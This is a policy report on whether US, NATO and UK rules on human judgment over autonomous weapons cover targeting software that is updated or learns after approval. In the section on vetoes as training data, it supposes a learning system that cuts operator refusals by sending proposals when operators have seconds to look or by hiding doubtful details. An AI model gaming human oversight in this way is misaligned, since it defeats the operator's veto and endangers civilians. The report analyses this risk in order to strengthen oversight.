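# Human judgment rules for weapons and systems that learn

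## Human judgment rules and the ways a weapon can change

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Governments have argued for more than a decade over what role people must keep in using such weapons. The United States adopted the first formal national policy in 2012. NATO has since agreed on principles for its members' military use of AI, and states are discussing a possible international instrument under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Though their wording differs, these efforts aim to keep human judgment in the use of force, and often to let someone stop an attack that is going wrong. Officials mostly check that a weapon meets these aims before it enters service. But its software can change afterwards, and software that learns can change in response to what happens in the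 field, including times when an operator overruled it.

### The loop and the judgment requirement

In public debate, people usually classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no approval after activation and nobody supervises its choices.

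The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches the "loop" terms to those used in US policy: "in the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons. The match is a little rough because the directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. The supervisor has a veto, the power to refuse a proposed target or stop an engagement, but the weapon can fire without anyone's approval.

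The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive, though senior officers have assumed that it states the rule. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen published by the research institute CSIS, quotes an army colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who believed that a human had to authorise each engagement. Allen replied that no Pentagon policy required this. He was writing about the 2012 text, but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) interprets the 2023 version the same way. On this interpretation, judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a commander who assesses the surroundings and decides to launch has exercised it, even if the weapon then picks its targets alone.

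A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and allows the right level of human judgment to differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. If this flexibility lets a person exercise judgment mainly before launch, that judgment rests on an expectation of what the weapon will do.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank them. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the seeker onto a particular tank and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. CSIS gives the Israeli Harpy as an example of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy is a drone that can loiter over a region for up to nine hours. When it detects radio emissions that match its onboard library of enemy radars, it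 homes in on the source and attacks.

The boundary between the two types is less clear than these examples suggest. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, while a model of tank is only a general class. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and whether the commander's original choice still covers what it finds. Writing in July 2026, during the Pentagon's 90-day review of the directive, Tan asked the Pentagon to settle such cases.

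Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A fully autonomous weapon may run the same code for decades, and a semi-autonomous one may rank targets with a model that its makers retrain every week. The Harpy needs no machine learning. The situation around Tan's swarm has changed, but the swarm itself has not.

### Four kinds of change

In machine learning, developers run a learning algorithm over training data to produce a model. The model's parameters, often millions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. In the formula y = f(x; θ, m), x is the sensor data, θ is the parameters, m is any context or stored memory the system consults, and y is the output, such as a score for how likely a vehicle is to be a tank. The ways a weapon can change differ in which of these terms changes and when.

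A *frozen model* keeps θ fixed while it is in use. If it also starts each mission with the same m, the same image should get the same score in March and in October. The surroundings still change, and CSIS warned that a model can perform worse if nobody retrains it to match. Operators might notice that it now misses vehicles it used to detect. Engineers can then compare the installed file with the one the reviewers approved to confirm that the software hasn't changed.

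With a *release update*, developers train a new version away from the battlefield and then install it. They typically assemble a larger new dataset that better reflects current conditions, run the learning algorithm again and replace θ on a known date. Many people have a chance to notice the change, because the old and new versions exist side by side. Testers can do regression testing, which means repeating the earlier tests on the new version to check that nothing that worked has broken. The operator is in a worse position to notice, because they can't tell from a version number that the model now handles snow better and river crossings worse.

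*Learning in use* is a change to a system's parameters or stored memory during operations, without a new release. When the parameters change, engineers often call it online learning. For example, a reusable drone might adjust its target recognition after every sortie, using what its operators confirmed and refused. Two such drones could leave the factory identical and differ within a month. No release would prompt a new test, so the first person to notice the difference may well be an operator surprised by the drone's behavior. People outside the unit would learn of it only if the drone recorded its changes and somebody examined the record.

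The easiest case to overlook is a *frozen model that still adjusts to context or stored memory*. A large language model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, yet an early instruction changes its later answers. In a weapon, a spoken order to ignore vehicles on the north road would change what the system proposed without changing θ. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* mentions a $100 million Pentagon prize, launched in 2026, for voice-controlled drone swarms, and any such swarm must store its orders somewhere. If the context clears when the mission ends, the system returns to the state that testers saw. If the system writes notes that carry over to the next mission, it is learning in use, although its parameters have not changed. An inspector who compared only parameter files would miss this, and the operator on the next shift might not know about the earlier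 order.

### Adaptive weapons and adaptive adversaries

The word "adaptive" can be misleading because the Department of Defense directive uses it to describe the enemy. The directive requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. An adaptive system, by contrast, is one whose own behaviour changes after approval in response to data or feedback.

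The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* recounts a scenario from a May 2025 symposium that shows the difference between an enemy adapting and a weapon changing. An enemy put tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous targeting system stopped recognising the tanks as military objectives. At that point only the enemy had adapted. The weapon changed when its owners responded with a software update. The two US army lawyers who wrote the article think forces may sometimes need such updates within hours. A weapon that runs a frozen model can pass a demanding test against a crafty opponent, so passing is no evidence of how the weapon would behave after it had changed.

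Learning in use would connect the two, because the weapon would learn partly from the enemy's tricks. If the targeting system had learned in the field to associate tyres with tanks, an enemy who worked this out could hang tyres on farm lorries and draw fire onto them. With a release update, engineers at least have a chance to catch a bad association before it reaches the front.

### How a veto becomes training data

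Suppose a model scores a truck at 0.9 on a scale from 0 (certainly not a military target) to 1 (certainly one). The system proposes an attack and the operator refuses. If the system stores the image, the score and the refusal, developers can use the record in two different ways.

They can treat the refusal as a correction label. The image is added to the training set marked "not a target", and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty for disagreeing with that label. A common penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's score. The penalty is about 2.3 at a score of 0.9 and about 0.1 at a score of 0.1, so training lowers the score of this truck and of images that resemble it. Whether this is useful depends on why the operator refused. If the truck was civilian, the label is correct. If it was a military truck and the operator refused because it was beside a school,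 or to save ammunition, the label is false and the model becomes worse at recognising trucks. A log that records refusals without reasons does not distinguish these cases.

Developers can also treat the refusal as a lost reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a higher score. If a successful engagement earns 1 and a vetoed or failed one earns 0, the expected reward is (1 − v)s, where v is the probability that the operator vetoes a proposal and s is the probability that an engagement that goes ahead succeeds. Training favours whatever raises this number. The system can raise it by proposing targets that operators would rightly approve, which is what the designers want. It can also raise it by making refusals rarer in other ways, such as sending proposals when the operator has only seconds to look, or leaving a doubtful detail off the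 screen. The formula does not distinguish between these behaviours, and experiments are needed to find out whether training actually produces the unwanted ones.

A release update can use the refusal in either way, and engineers can read the log beforehand and discard misleading entries. With learning in use, the software may change within minutes of the refusal, before anyone has asked the operator for a reason. It is not publicly known whether any armed force yet trains targeting software on its operators' refusals.

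### How armed forces update fielded systems

Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, and it points to release updates. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian and allied firms would get access to millions of drone videos. The material includes targets taking evasive action, according to DroneXL (2026), so the enemy's adaptations are becoming training data. British companies gained access in September through Avengers AI Labs (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to twelve firms are involved.

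The data stays inside the Ukrainian system. Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at the defence ministry, told the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media that developers submit their code to "a secure platform where model training takes place". The training he described therefore happens there, not aboard a drone in flight. Retrained models can still reach the front quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the industry trains small models on small datasets to run on cheap onboard chips, partly because developers can quickly retrain and upgrade such models as conditions change.

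Russia appears to be building something similar. Its defence ministry has announced a platform that gives developers of unmanned systems access to combat data for training. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reported that more than 40 organisations had joined, though the figure deserves some caution because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet. There is better evidence on one Russian weapon, the V2U drone. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found no communication parts for operator control, but enough computing power to run AI perception and decision software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded from this that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat, and that it continues to iterate on the deployment despite civilian casualties. An operator cannot veto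 such a drone's decisions in flight. Its autonomy does not mean that it learns, however, and it has little chance to learn from its own experience because it destroys itself when it attacks.

Much less is public about US practice. Under the Department of Defense directive, testers confirm that autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This suggests that the Pentagon expects frequent updates, but doesn't show how often they happen. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no public indication as of April 2026 that the Pentagon was running a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, inside an autonomous weapon.

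No fielded weapon is publicly known to learn in use. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, judged in June 2025 that machine learning let drones perform pre-trained tasks but not adapt to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning. That assessment is eighteen months old in a fast-moving field. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reported that militaries were increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre calls for continuous, rapid update cycles and for adaptability to be a design requirement for AI-enabled systems in tactical use. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can rule out. Analysts who recover a drone can identify its chips, but they would need its original parameters to tell whether these had changed since it entered service.

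Rapid updates are already a practical problem, while learning in use is still a possibility that armed forces are considering. Both raise the question of whether the existing rules cover a system that changes after its approval. If so, can the commander who launches the weapon and the operator who may have to stop it still exercise human judgment when their expectations are based on an earlier version?

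## The case that the US directive already covers systems that change

About half of the testing section in Directive 3000.09 deals with what happens to a weapon after its first operational tests. Defenders of the US rules can therefore argue that the drafters expected weapons to change and planned for it. This argument depends on the directive's exact wording, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026.

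### Which text is in force

President Trump gave the order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive, and it requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. That week the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, a commentary on the order, still treated the update as unfinished.

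A search of public sources up to 2 December 2026 found no revised directive, so on the public record the version of 25 January 2023 still applies. An unpublished revision could still exist, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but the committees can receive that briefing in private.

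The next version of the directive must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which offers some hints about what it will contain. Agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Military AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A clause directly relevant to weapons that change says that no company or adversary may be able to "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is probably aimed at suppliers who might push an unwanted update. Read literally, it would also restrict learning in use, because an enemy who could teach a weapon the wrong behavior by showing it misleading examples would be modifying it.

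### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 text replaced the original of November 2012. The Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, told reporters that this timetable had driven the release. In January, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him calling it "not a major policy change", and a February article (Breaking Defense, 2023) quotes him on "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

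The 2023 directive dropped the word "human" from part of its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the change matters less than it seems. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 definition as a weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition has only "an operator". Since the glossary defines an operator as a person, the Pentagon could not satisfy the directive by using a second AI system as the operator.

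The directive has required retesting of changed weapons since 2012. The original version required a regression test of changed software and used the terms "operating state" and "state transition matrix". The 2023 version drops the words "regression test" and requires the "best-available DoD means and methods" instead. It also leaves more to the direction of the operational test office, which oversees realistic testing of weapons. These changes give testers more freedom to use newer methods and to decide how much testing to repeat.

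The 2023 revision of the directive added requirements specific to AI. Testers must verify that a weapon's AI is robust, and the weapon must be consistent with ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of these principles calls for testing and assurance of AI systems "across their entire life cycles", which a single test before fielding probably would not satisfy.

The Department of Defense says the update also clarified which autonomous weapons need senior review, meaning approval from top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that under the old procedure "it wasn’t necessarily clear what to do." He credited the new version with "putting in place the mechanics" for carrying out reviews.

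Those mechanics include a working group of officials that advises, on request, whether a particular weapon needs senior approval. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported the group's creation. A programme manager who is unsure whether a retrained model makes an approved drone a new weapon can ask the group. The directive has excluded cyber weapons since 2012, so it does not apply to a learning program that attacks computer networks.

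### The clauses that apply after a change

Suppose engineers retrain an armed drone's recognition model a year after the drone entered service. The drone has passed its initial operational test and evaluation, the main trial under realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense directive, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that reflect the system's status, and for "other relevant changes". Each new or revised operating state gets further tests. The service that owns the drone must also provide for monitoring to identify when changes in the drone's design or surroundings call for more testing.

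The directive requires new approval for the drone if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those already reviewed that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve the drone before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, they also check that a monitoring regime is in place for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use", and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

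These procedures serve a requirement that testing and training give sufficient confidence that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments". A drone that has learned to treat farm lorries as tanks no longer functions as anticipated, even if it passed its tests last year. The directive also requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when a complex system interacts with a complex environment. Faulty behaviour learned from operators' refusals would be a fair example.

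The directive also requires commanders to use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing, certification and approval. This may be the most useful clause for applying the directive to weapons that learn in use. A commander who launches a drone that has learned to behave very differently from the tested version is arguably not using it consistently with its testing, even if no engineer has released an update.

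Finally, some of the directive's safeguards work regardless of how the software acquired its behaviour. A weapon must stop or get further input from its operator if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. Operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. The wording doesn't exclude learning from these functions, so a unit could switch learning off before a mission in unfamiliar terrain. But an operator can deactivate a function only while the weapon is within reach of a signal, and the limits on time and area would not stop a drone from attacking the wrong lorry within them.

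The case is strong for a release update, which has a date, an old version and a new one, and the directive plainly requires testing the difference. The directive also covers a frozen model in changed surroundings, because the monitoring duty extends to the operating environment. The case is harder to make for learning in use. If every adjustment to the parameters is a "change to the system", each one needs appropriate testing, so a drone that adjusts itself after every sortie would need testing after every sortie. The clause doesn't state that testing must come before the next use, but later testing could hardly give anyone confidence in the meantime. The simplest way to comply would be to store the proposed adjustments and install them only after engineers had tested them, which would turn learning in use into a series of release updates.

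A developer could answer that the Pentagon approved a weapon that learns, so the weapon is working as designed whatever it learns. The directive doesn't settle this, because its glossary defines neither "system algorithms" nor "substantially". In the formula y = f(x; θ, m), "system algorithms" might mean only the program f and the procedure by which it learns, and then new parameters θ would never trigger a senior review. Or the term might include the parameters, and then every retraining would count as a difference, and the need for a review would depend on whether that difference was substantial. The directive also has no rule for small changes that add up.

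The developer's reading is weaker against the testing clause than against the senior review clause. The phrase "any further changes" is broad, and the testing clause's stated purpose is to protect safety features that might be degraded. Learning can degrade a feature as badly as a programmer's mistake can. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive prohibits no particular kind of weapon, so a weapon that learns could still be approved if its makers could show how testing would keep up with its changes.

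### Would a neural network's changes show up in a state transition matrix?

The directive singles out changes to a weapon's state transition matrix, which may require operational testing of the whole system again. Its glossary defines this as a matrix that characterises the system's ability to move from one operating state to another. Such a matrix suits conventional control software, in which programmers write out a machine's modes and the permitted moves between them.

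A drone might have four operating states: searching for targets, proposing a target to its operator, attacking, and sitting disarmed in a "safe" state. In the matrix below, 1 means the software permits a direct move from the state on the left to the state at the top, and 0 means it doesn't.

| From / to | Search | Propose | Attack | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Propose | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
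| Attack | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When the operator approves a proposal, the drone moves from "propose" to "attack". After a veto, it returns to "search". The important entry is the 0 in the first row, which means the drone can't go from "search" to "attack" without making a proposal.

If engineers add a rule allowing the drone to attack by itself when it loses its radio link, the 0 in the first row becomes a 1. The clause works well here because anyone who compares the old and new matrices will see the change and see that it removes the operator's veto in some conditions.

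Suppose instead that the engineers retrain the neural network that recognises targets. The drone proposes any vehicle that scores above 0.8. A lorry under a tarpaulin used to score 0.3 and now scores 0.9, so the drone proposes it. The software always permitted the move from "search" to "propose", so every entry in the matrix stays the same even though the drone now proposes different vehicles.

Engineers could make the matrix more informative by replacing each 1 with a frequency. If the drone examines 1,000 vehicles and proposes 50, the entry for "search" to "propose" is 0.05. This would reveal if the drone suddenly began proposing targets much more often, but it could still miss a serious fault. If 45 of the 50 proposals were military vehicles before retraining and only 30 are afterwards, the number of civilian vehicles proposed has quadrupled, from 5 to 20, but the entry is still 0.05.

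The frequency of moves from "propose" back to "search" would show how often operators veto the drone's proposals. If operators refuse 5 proposals in 50 before retraining and 2 in 50 afterwards, the entry falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The same drop could occur because the drone has become better at finding lawful targets or because it has started making proposals when operators have less time to object.

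The clause can also be read more broadly. The glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which is broad enough to include a network's parameters, since these form a vector. Stored memory fits the definition even better. Each learning step would then create a new operating state that needs additional tests. The Congressional Research Service's primer on the directive, by Kelley Sayler, supports something like this reading. It gives machine learning as an example of how a system's operating state could change, and concludes that the system would have to go through testing again.

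Taken literally, this reading is unworkable. A network with only 300 parameters, each limited to two values, would have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real networks have many more parameters. Nobody could write out the matrix or test every state. A practical compromise, which the definition allows but does not require, would be to define a few summary variables, such as the model version, whether learning is switched on, and whether the system has changed since its last test. Learning in use would then count as a move from "as tested" to "changed since test", and engineers could block the drone from attacking in the second state.

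A neural network's changes would therefore not normally appear in the matrix unless engineers designed it to show them. But the matrix is used only to decide whether a change may need a new operational test of the whole system. The basic duty to test "any further changes" doesn't depend on the matrix, so this is a smaller problem for the directive's defenders than it may seem.

### The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons

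Many weapons never go through senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons unless they have a mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. It also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles.

The first exemption is awkward for weapons that learn from vetoes because it covers semi-autonomous weapons. A person selects their targets, so they are the type most likely to produce a steady supply of approvals and refusals. The makers of such a weapon could retrain its targeting model on the refusals every week without the three senior officials examining the original system or the changes. By contrast, a fully autonomous weapon with fixed software and no operator to overrule it might need two reviews.

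The exemption probably covers much of what the United States uses. Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon hasn't said so directly. Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of how people use them. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

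The drafters had an understandable reason to exempt semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. If a person chooses every target, a software mistake alone should not cause an attack. The directive still applies to these weapons. Its requirement to allow appropriate human judgment covers them by name, as do its rules on testing, retesting and monitoring, which apply whatever procurement route a programme takes. Lawyers must conduct a legal review of the acquisition or modification of a semi-autonomous weapon, just as they would for an autonomous one. Before development and again before fielding, officials should also document why they think the exemption applies.

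The directive also aims to prevent abuse of the exemption. Weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes need senior review, unless another exemption applies. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. A unit would therefore need approval before changing a setting to let an Altius attack without human approval, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

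This reply answers the claim that semi-autonomous weapons that learn escape scrutiny altogether, but the rules for them still differ from those for weapons that need senior review. Only the senior review requires officials outside the programme to verify that operators have been shown to exercise appropriate judgment with the weapon. The monitoring rule for exempt weapons is also narrower. It covers changes in "system design or operational environment", while the senior review adds "data inputs" and "use". A log of operators' refusals is a data input, and a habit of approving proposals more quickly is a change in use. A careful test office could look for both under the general rule, but the directive lists data inputs and use only for weapons that need senior approval.

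The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" raises a related difficulty. The term means a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a learning system leaves a doubtful detail off the screen and the operator approves an attack they would otherwise have refused, the attack counts as intended under this definition. The directive partly addresses this by listing "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes of failure. But testers who counted only attacks on targets that nobody had approved would miss the problem.

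Learning software that isn't part of a weapon may also fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think mainly of the drone or missile that delivers the force. Modern targeting software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets to many weapons and recommend when to strike. In March 2026 the Pentagon made one such product, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme with its own place in the budget. CSIS wants the revised directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one.

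That change would close part of the gap. It would extend coverage to command software that could order an attack by itself, but not necessarily to software that learns to rank targets and leaves the decision to a person. If that ranking software counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules apply to it. If it counts as a separate planning tool, the directive may not apply at all, even though the software's suggestions affect every target the operator sees.

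### How officials and analysts read the directive

Scharre and Horowitz both described the directive as a set of procedures. It sets out what officials must check and who must approve, without deciding in advance which autonomous weapons are acceptable. Horowitz has since told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to be adaptable to new technologies (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This supports the view that general phrases such as "any further changes" are meant to cover methods the drafters couldn't foresee.

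Allen and Sayler both deny that the directive requires a person to approve each attack. Basumallik and colleagues quote Sayler's view that the decision to deploy the weapon can be enough. This makes the testing rules more important, because if the weapon's behaviour has changed and nobody has retested it, a commander who decides only before launch is judging it by how it used to behave.

A Defense Department official described the policy differently, telling NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text contains no such rule. The official may have been describing practice, which would fit Tan's account. Even so, someone who believes that a person approves every strike may expect that person to catch any faults introduced by retraining, and may see less need to test the system again.

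The 2023 version of the directive requires developmental and operational testing of AI in weapons. NOTUS therefore went too far when it reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. But the directive sets no numerical pass mark and prescribes no particular test for a retrained model. It assigns several Pentagon offices to write such standards. How well it covers a learning weapon depends largely on what those offices write and whether programmes follow those standards.

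Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that innovation may make an AI policy outdated within six months, which is a reason to doubt that any fixed text could be enough. The yearly reviews ordered in NSPM-11 are a response to this problem. They would help with new types of weapon, but they are too slow for an individual drone that changes between sorties. The Pentagon would still depend on testing and monitoring to deal with those changes.

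### Speed and risk in the January 2026 strategy

The people who apply these rules are under pressure to move quickly. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that "seemingly prized speed above all else", according to Basumallik and colleagues. It includes the phrase "speed wins" and an instruction that the department treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users want. In a speech that month, Hegseth also called it unacceptable that Pentagon staffing and committee cycles took months or years.

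The strategy did not replace the directive, which was still in force when the White House ordered an update to it in June. But much of the directive's language on retesting leaves room for judgment. Testing must be "appropriate" and "tailored", automated tools are to be used "whenever feasible", and a changed matrix "may" require a new test of the whole system. An official can therefore choose a light test of a retrained model for the sake of speed, or demand a thorough one out of concern about learned faults, without openly breaking a rule.

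Safety is a serious argument for correcting systems quickly. If operators discover that a drone mistakes ambulances for military lorries, and the correction takes six months to approve, the fault stays in the field for six months. The directive requires rapid reprogramming partly for this reason. Enemies also adapt, so an old model can become dangerous even if its software doesn't change. These are reasons to test and correct quickly, but not to skip the test that would show whether a correction had broken something else. The strategy's wording on imperfect alignment does not distinguish between testing quickly and skipping that test.

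There is little evidence on how programmes behave. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI.

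The GAO measured the projects against those tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, so its findings don't show that anyone violated the directive. It also examined only ten of the more than 300 projects under way, and some of those ten were at an early stage. Still, the defence of Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on monitoring after deployment, and the directive's wording offers limited reassurance if a project's own officials don't know whether that monitoring will happen.

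The pressure is unlikely to ease soon. Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the command's organisers were already working to a tight schedule. The office that helps teach Pentagon staff about responsible AI has grown more slowly. In 2023 it was allowed to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

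## The case that NATO's principles and allied safeguards are enough

Many of the difficulties with Directive 3000.09 come from its attempts to be precise. Phrases such as "system algorithms" and "state transition matrix" fit some changes to a weapon well and others badly. NATO's members have agreed on much broader commitments, and defenders can argue that this breadth is an advantage. A rule that covers any unintended behaviour should apply whether the behaviour came from a programmer's mistake, an enemy's trick or a log of operators' refusals.

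### The six principles and later additions

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, committed the alliance and its members to six Principles of Responsible Use. The principles apply to every kind of military AI and resemble the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. Lawfulness means complying with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict. Responsibility and accountability require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Explainability and traceability mean that people can understand an application well enough for their role and review the sources and procedures behind it. Bias mitigation means taking active steps to reduce unintended bias in software and datasets. The other two principles, reliability and governability, matter most for weapons that change.

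The reliability principle requires each application to have explicit, well-defined use cases. Members must test its safety, security and robustness within those use cases "across their entire life cycle", including through NATO or national certification. A drone's use case might be finding armoured vehicles on open ground in daylight. If the drone learns to propose farm lorries as targets, it is operating outside that use case, and its earlier tests no longer support its use. Unlike the US rule on senior review, the principle does not require a change to be "substantial" before it applies, so a developer can't avoid testing by arguing that each adjustment was small.

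Governability requires people to use an application for its intended functions and the application to allow appropriate human-machine interaction. There must also be a way to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. With drones, this could mean breaking off one attack or grounding the whole fleet. The principle doesn't specify who must be able to do this or how quickly, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

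In October 2022 NATO confirmed that the six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI. NATO revised the wider strategy in July 2024, partly in response to generative AI, and kept all six. Most of the additions were meant to put the principles into practice, including an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and validating AI, more assessment templates and review processes, and a future recommendation on good practice in testing and certification. The published summary of the revision doesn't mention systems that learn in use.

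More recent measures have focused on speed. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026, describes a plan that leaders endorsed in 2025 to bring new technology into members' forces within 24 months. The plan encourages members to accept risk, but it also provides for NATO "standards of approval" to build trust in new products. In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia for uncrewed systems began its first testing campaign.

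### Legal force and the missing certification standard

The principles are political commitments and do not change members' existing legal obligations. The published strategy contains no penalty for a member that ignores the principles. Each government applies them to its own forces, and NATO's agencies and commands apply them to the projects they run.

NATO created a Data and AI Review Board in 2022, with one nominee from each member, to turn the principles into usable tools. The board was to produce a certification standard as one of its main products. NATO described it as a "process standard", which usually means one that certifies how a team works and sets no score for the product to reach. Once the board issued the standard, NATO's own bodies would have to comply, and members could choose to adopt it. Until then, managers of NATO AI projects would periodically assess how well they were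 following the principles.

The board began work in February 2023 on the standard, which NATO (2023) said would help industries and institutions across the alliance. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the completion date. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) still described the board as developing it. Almost three years after the deadline, the timeline on NATO's innovation page lists the start of the work but not its completion. The board may have finished a version without announcing it, but companies would need to see the standard before they could build to it.

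### Why broad principles might be enough

The best argument for the principles is that they still apply even though AI has changed. NATO wrote them a year before ChatGPT was released and didn't need to change them when it revised its AI strategy to cover generative AI. If it had written detailed rules for the neural networks of 2021, its 32 members would probably have had to negotiate new ones by now.

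A generally worded rule is also less likely to miss a new kind of change. Under the US directive, a developer can argue that new parameters are not new "system algorithms". That argument does not work against a duty to test throughout the life cycle, which includes the period after a sortie.

On this view, NATO's short list of principles is a starting point, which NATO called a "baseline", and members know their own weapons, laws and test ranges well enough to write the detailed procedures. Members also have a practical reason to write them carefully, because they fight together and share software. A government that neglected testing might find its allies reluctant to use what it built. Before British forces use foreign AI, for example, a responsible official must be satisfied that it meets UK policy, even if Britain will train the system further.

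The argument depends on what members actually write. Britain offers a good test because much of its rulebook is public.

### What Britain requires of systems that learn

The British rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which uses "must" for compulsory rules and "should" for recommended practice. It covers more software than the US directive, including decision-support tools that allocate tasks or suggest tactics. A program that ranks targets for a person would therefore fall under JSP 936 even if officials treated it as a planning tool. The riskiest projects need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, from a minister.

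The UK Ministry of Defence expected some systems to learn after deployment. Its JSP 936 describes autonomous systems that may use machine learning to change their own actions without human intervention. It also requires the people responsible for a system to reduce the risk of unexpected harm as the system learns or changes.

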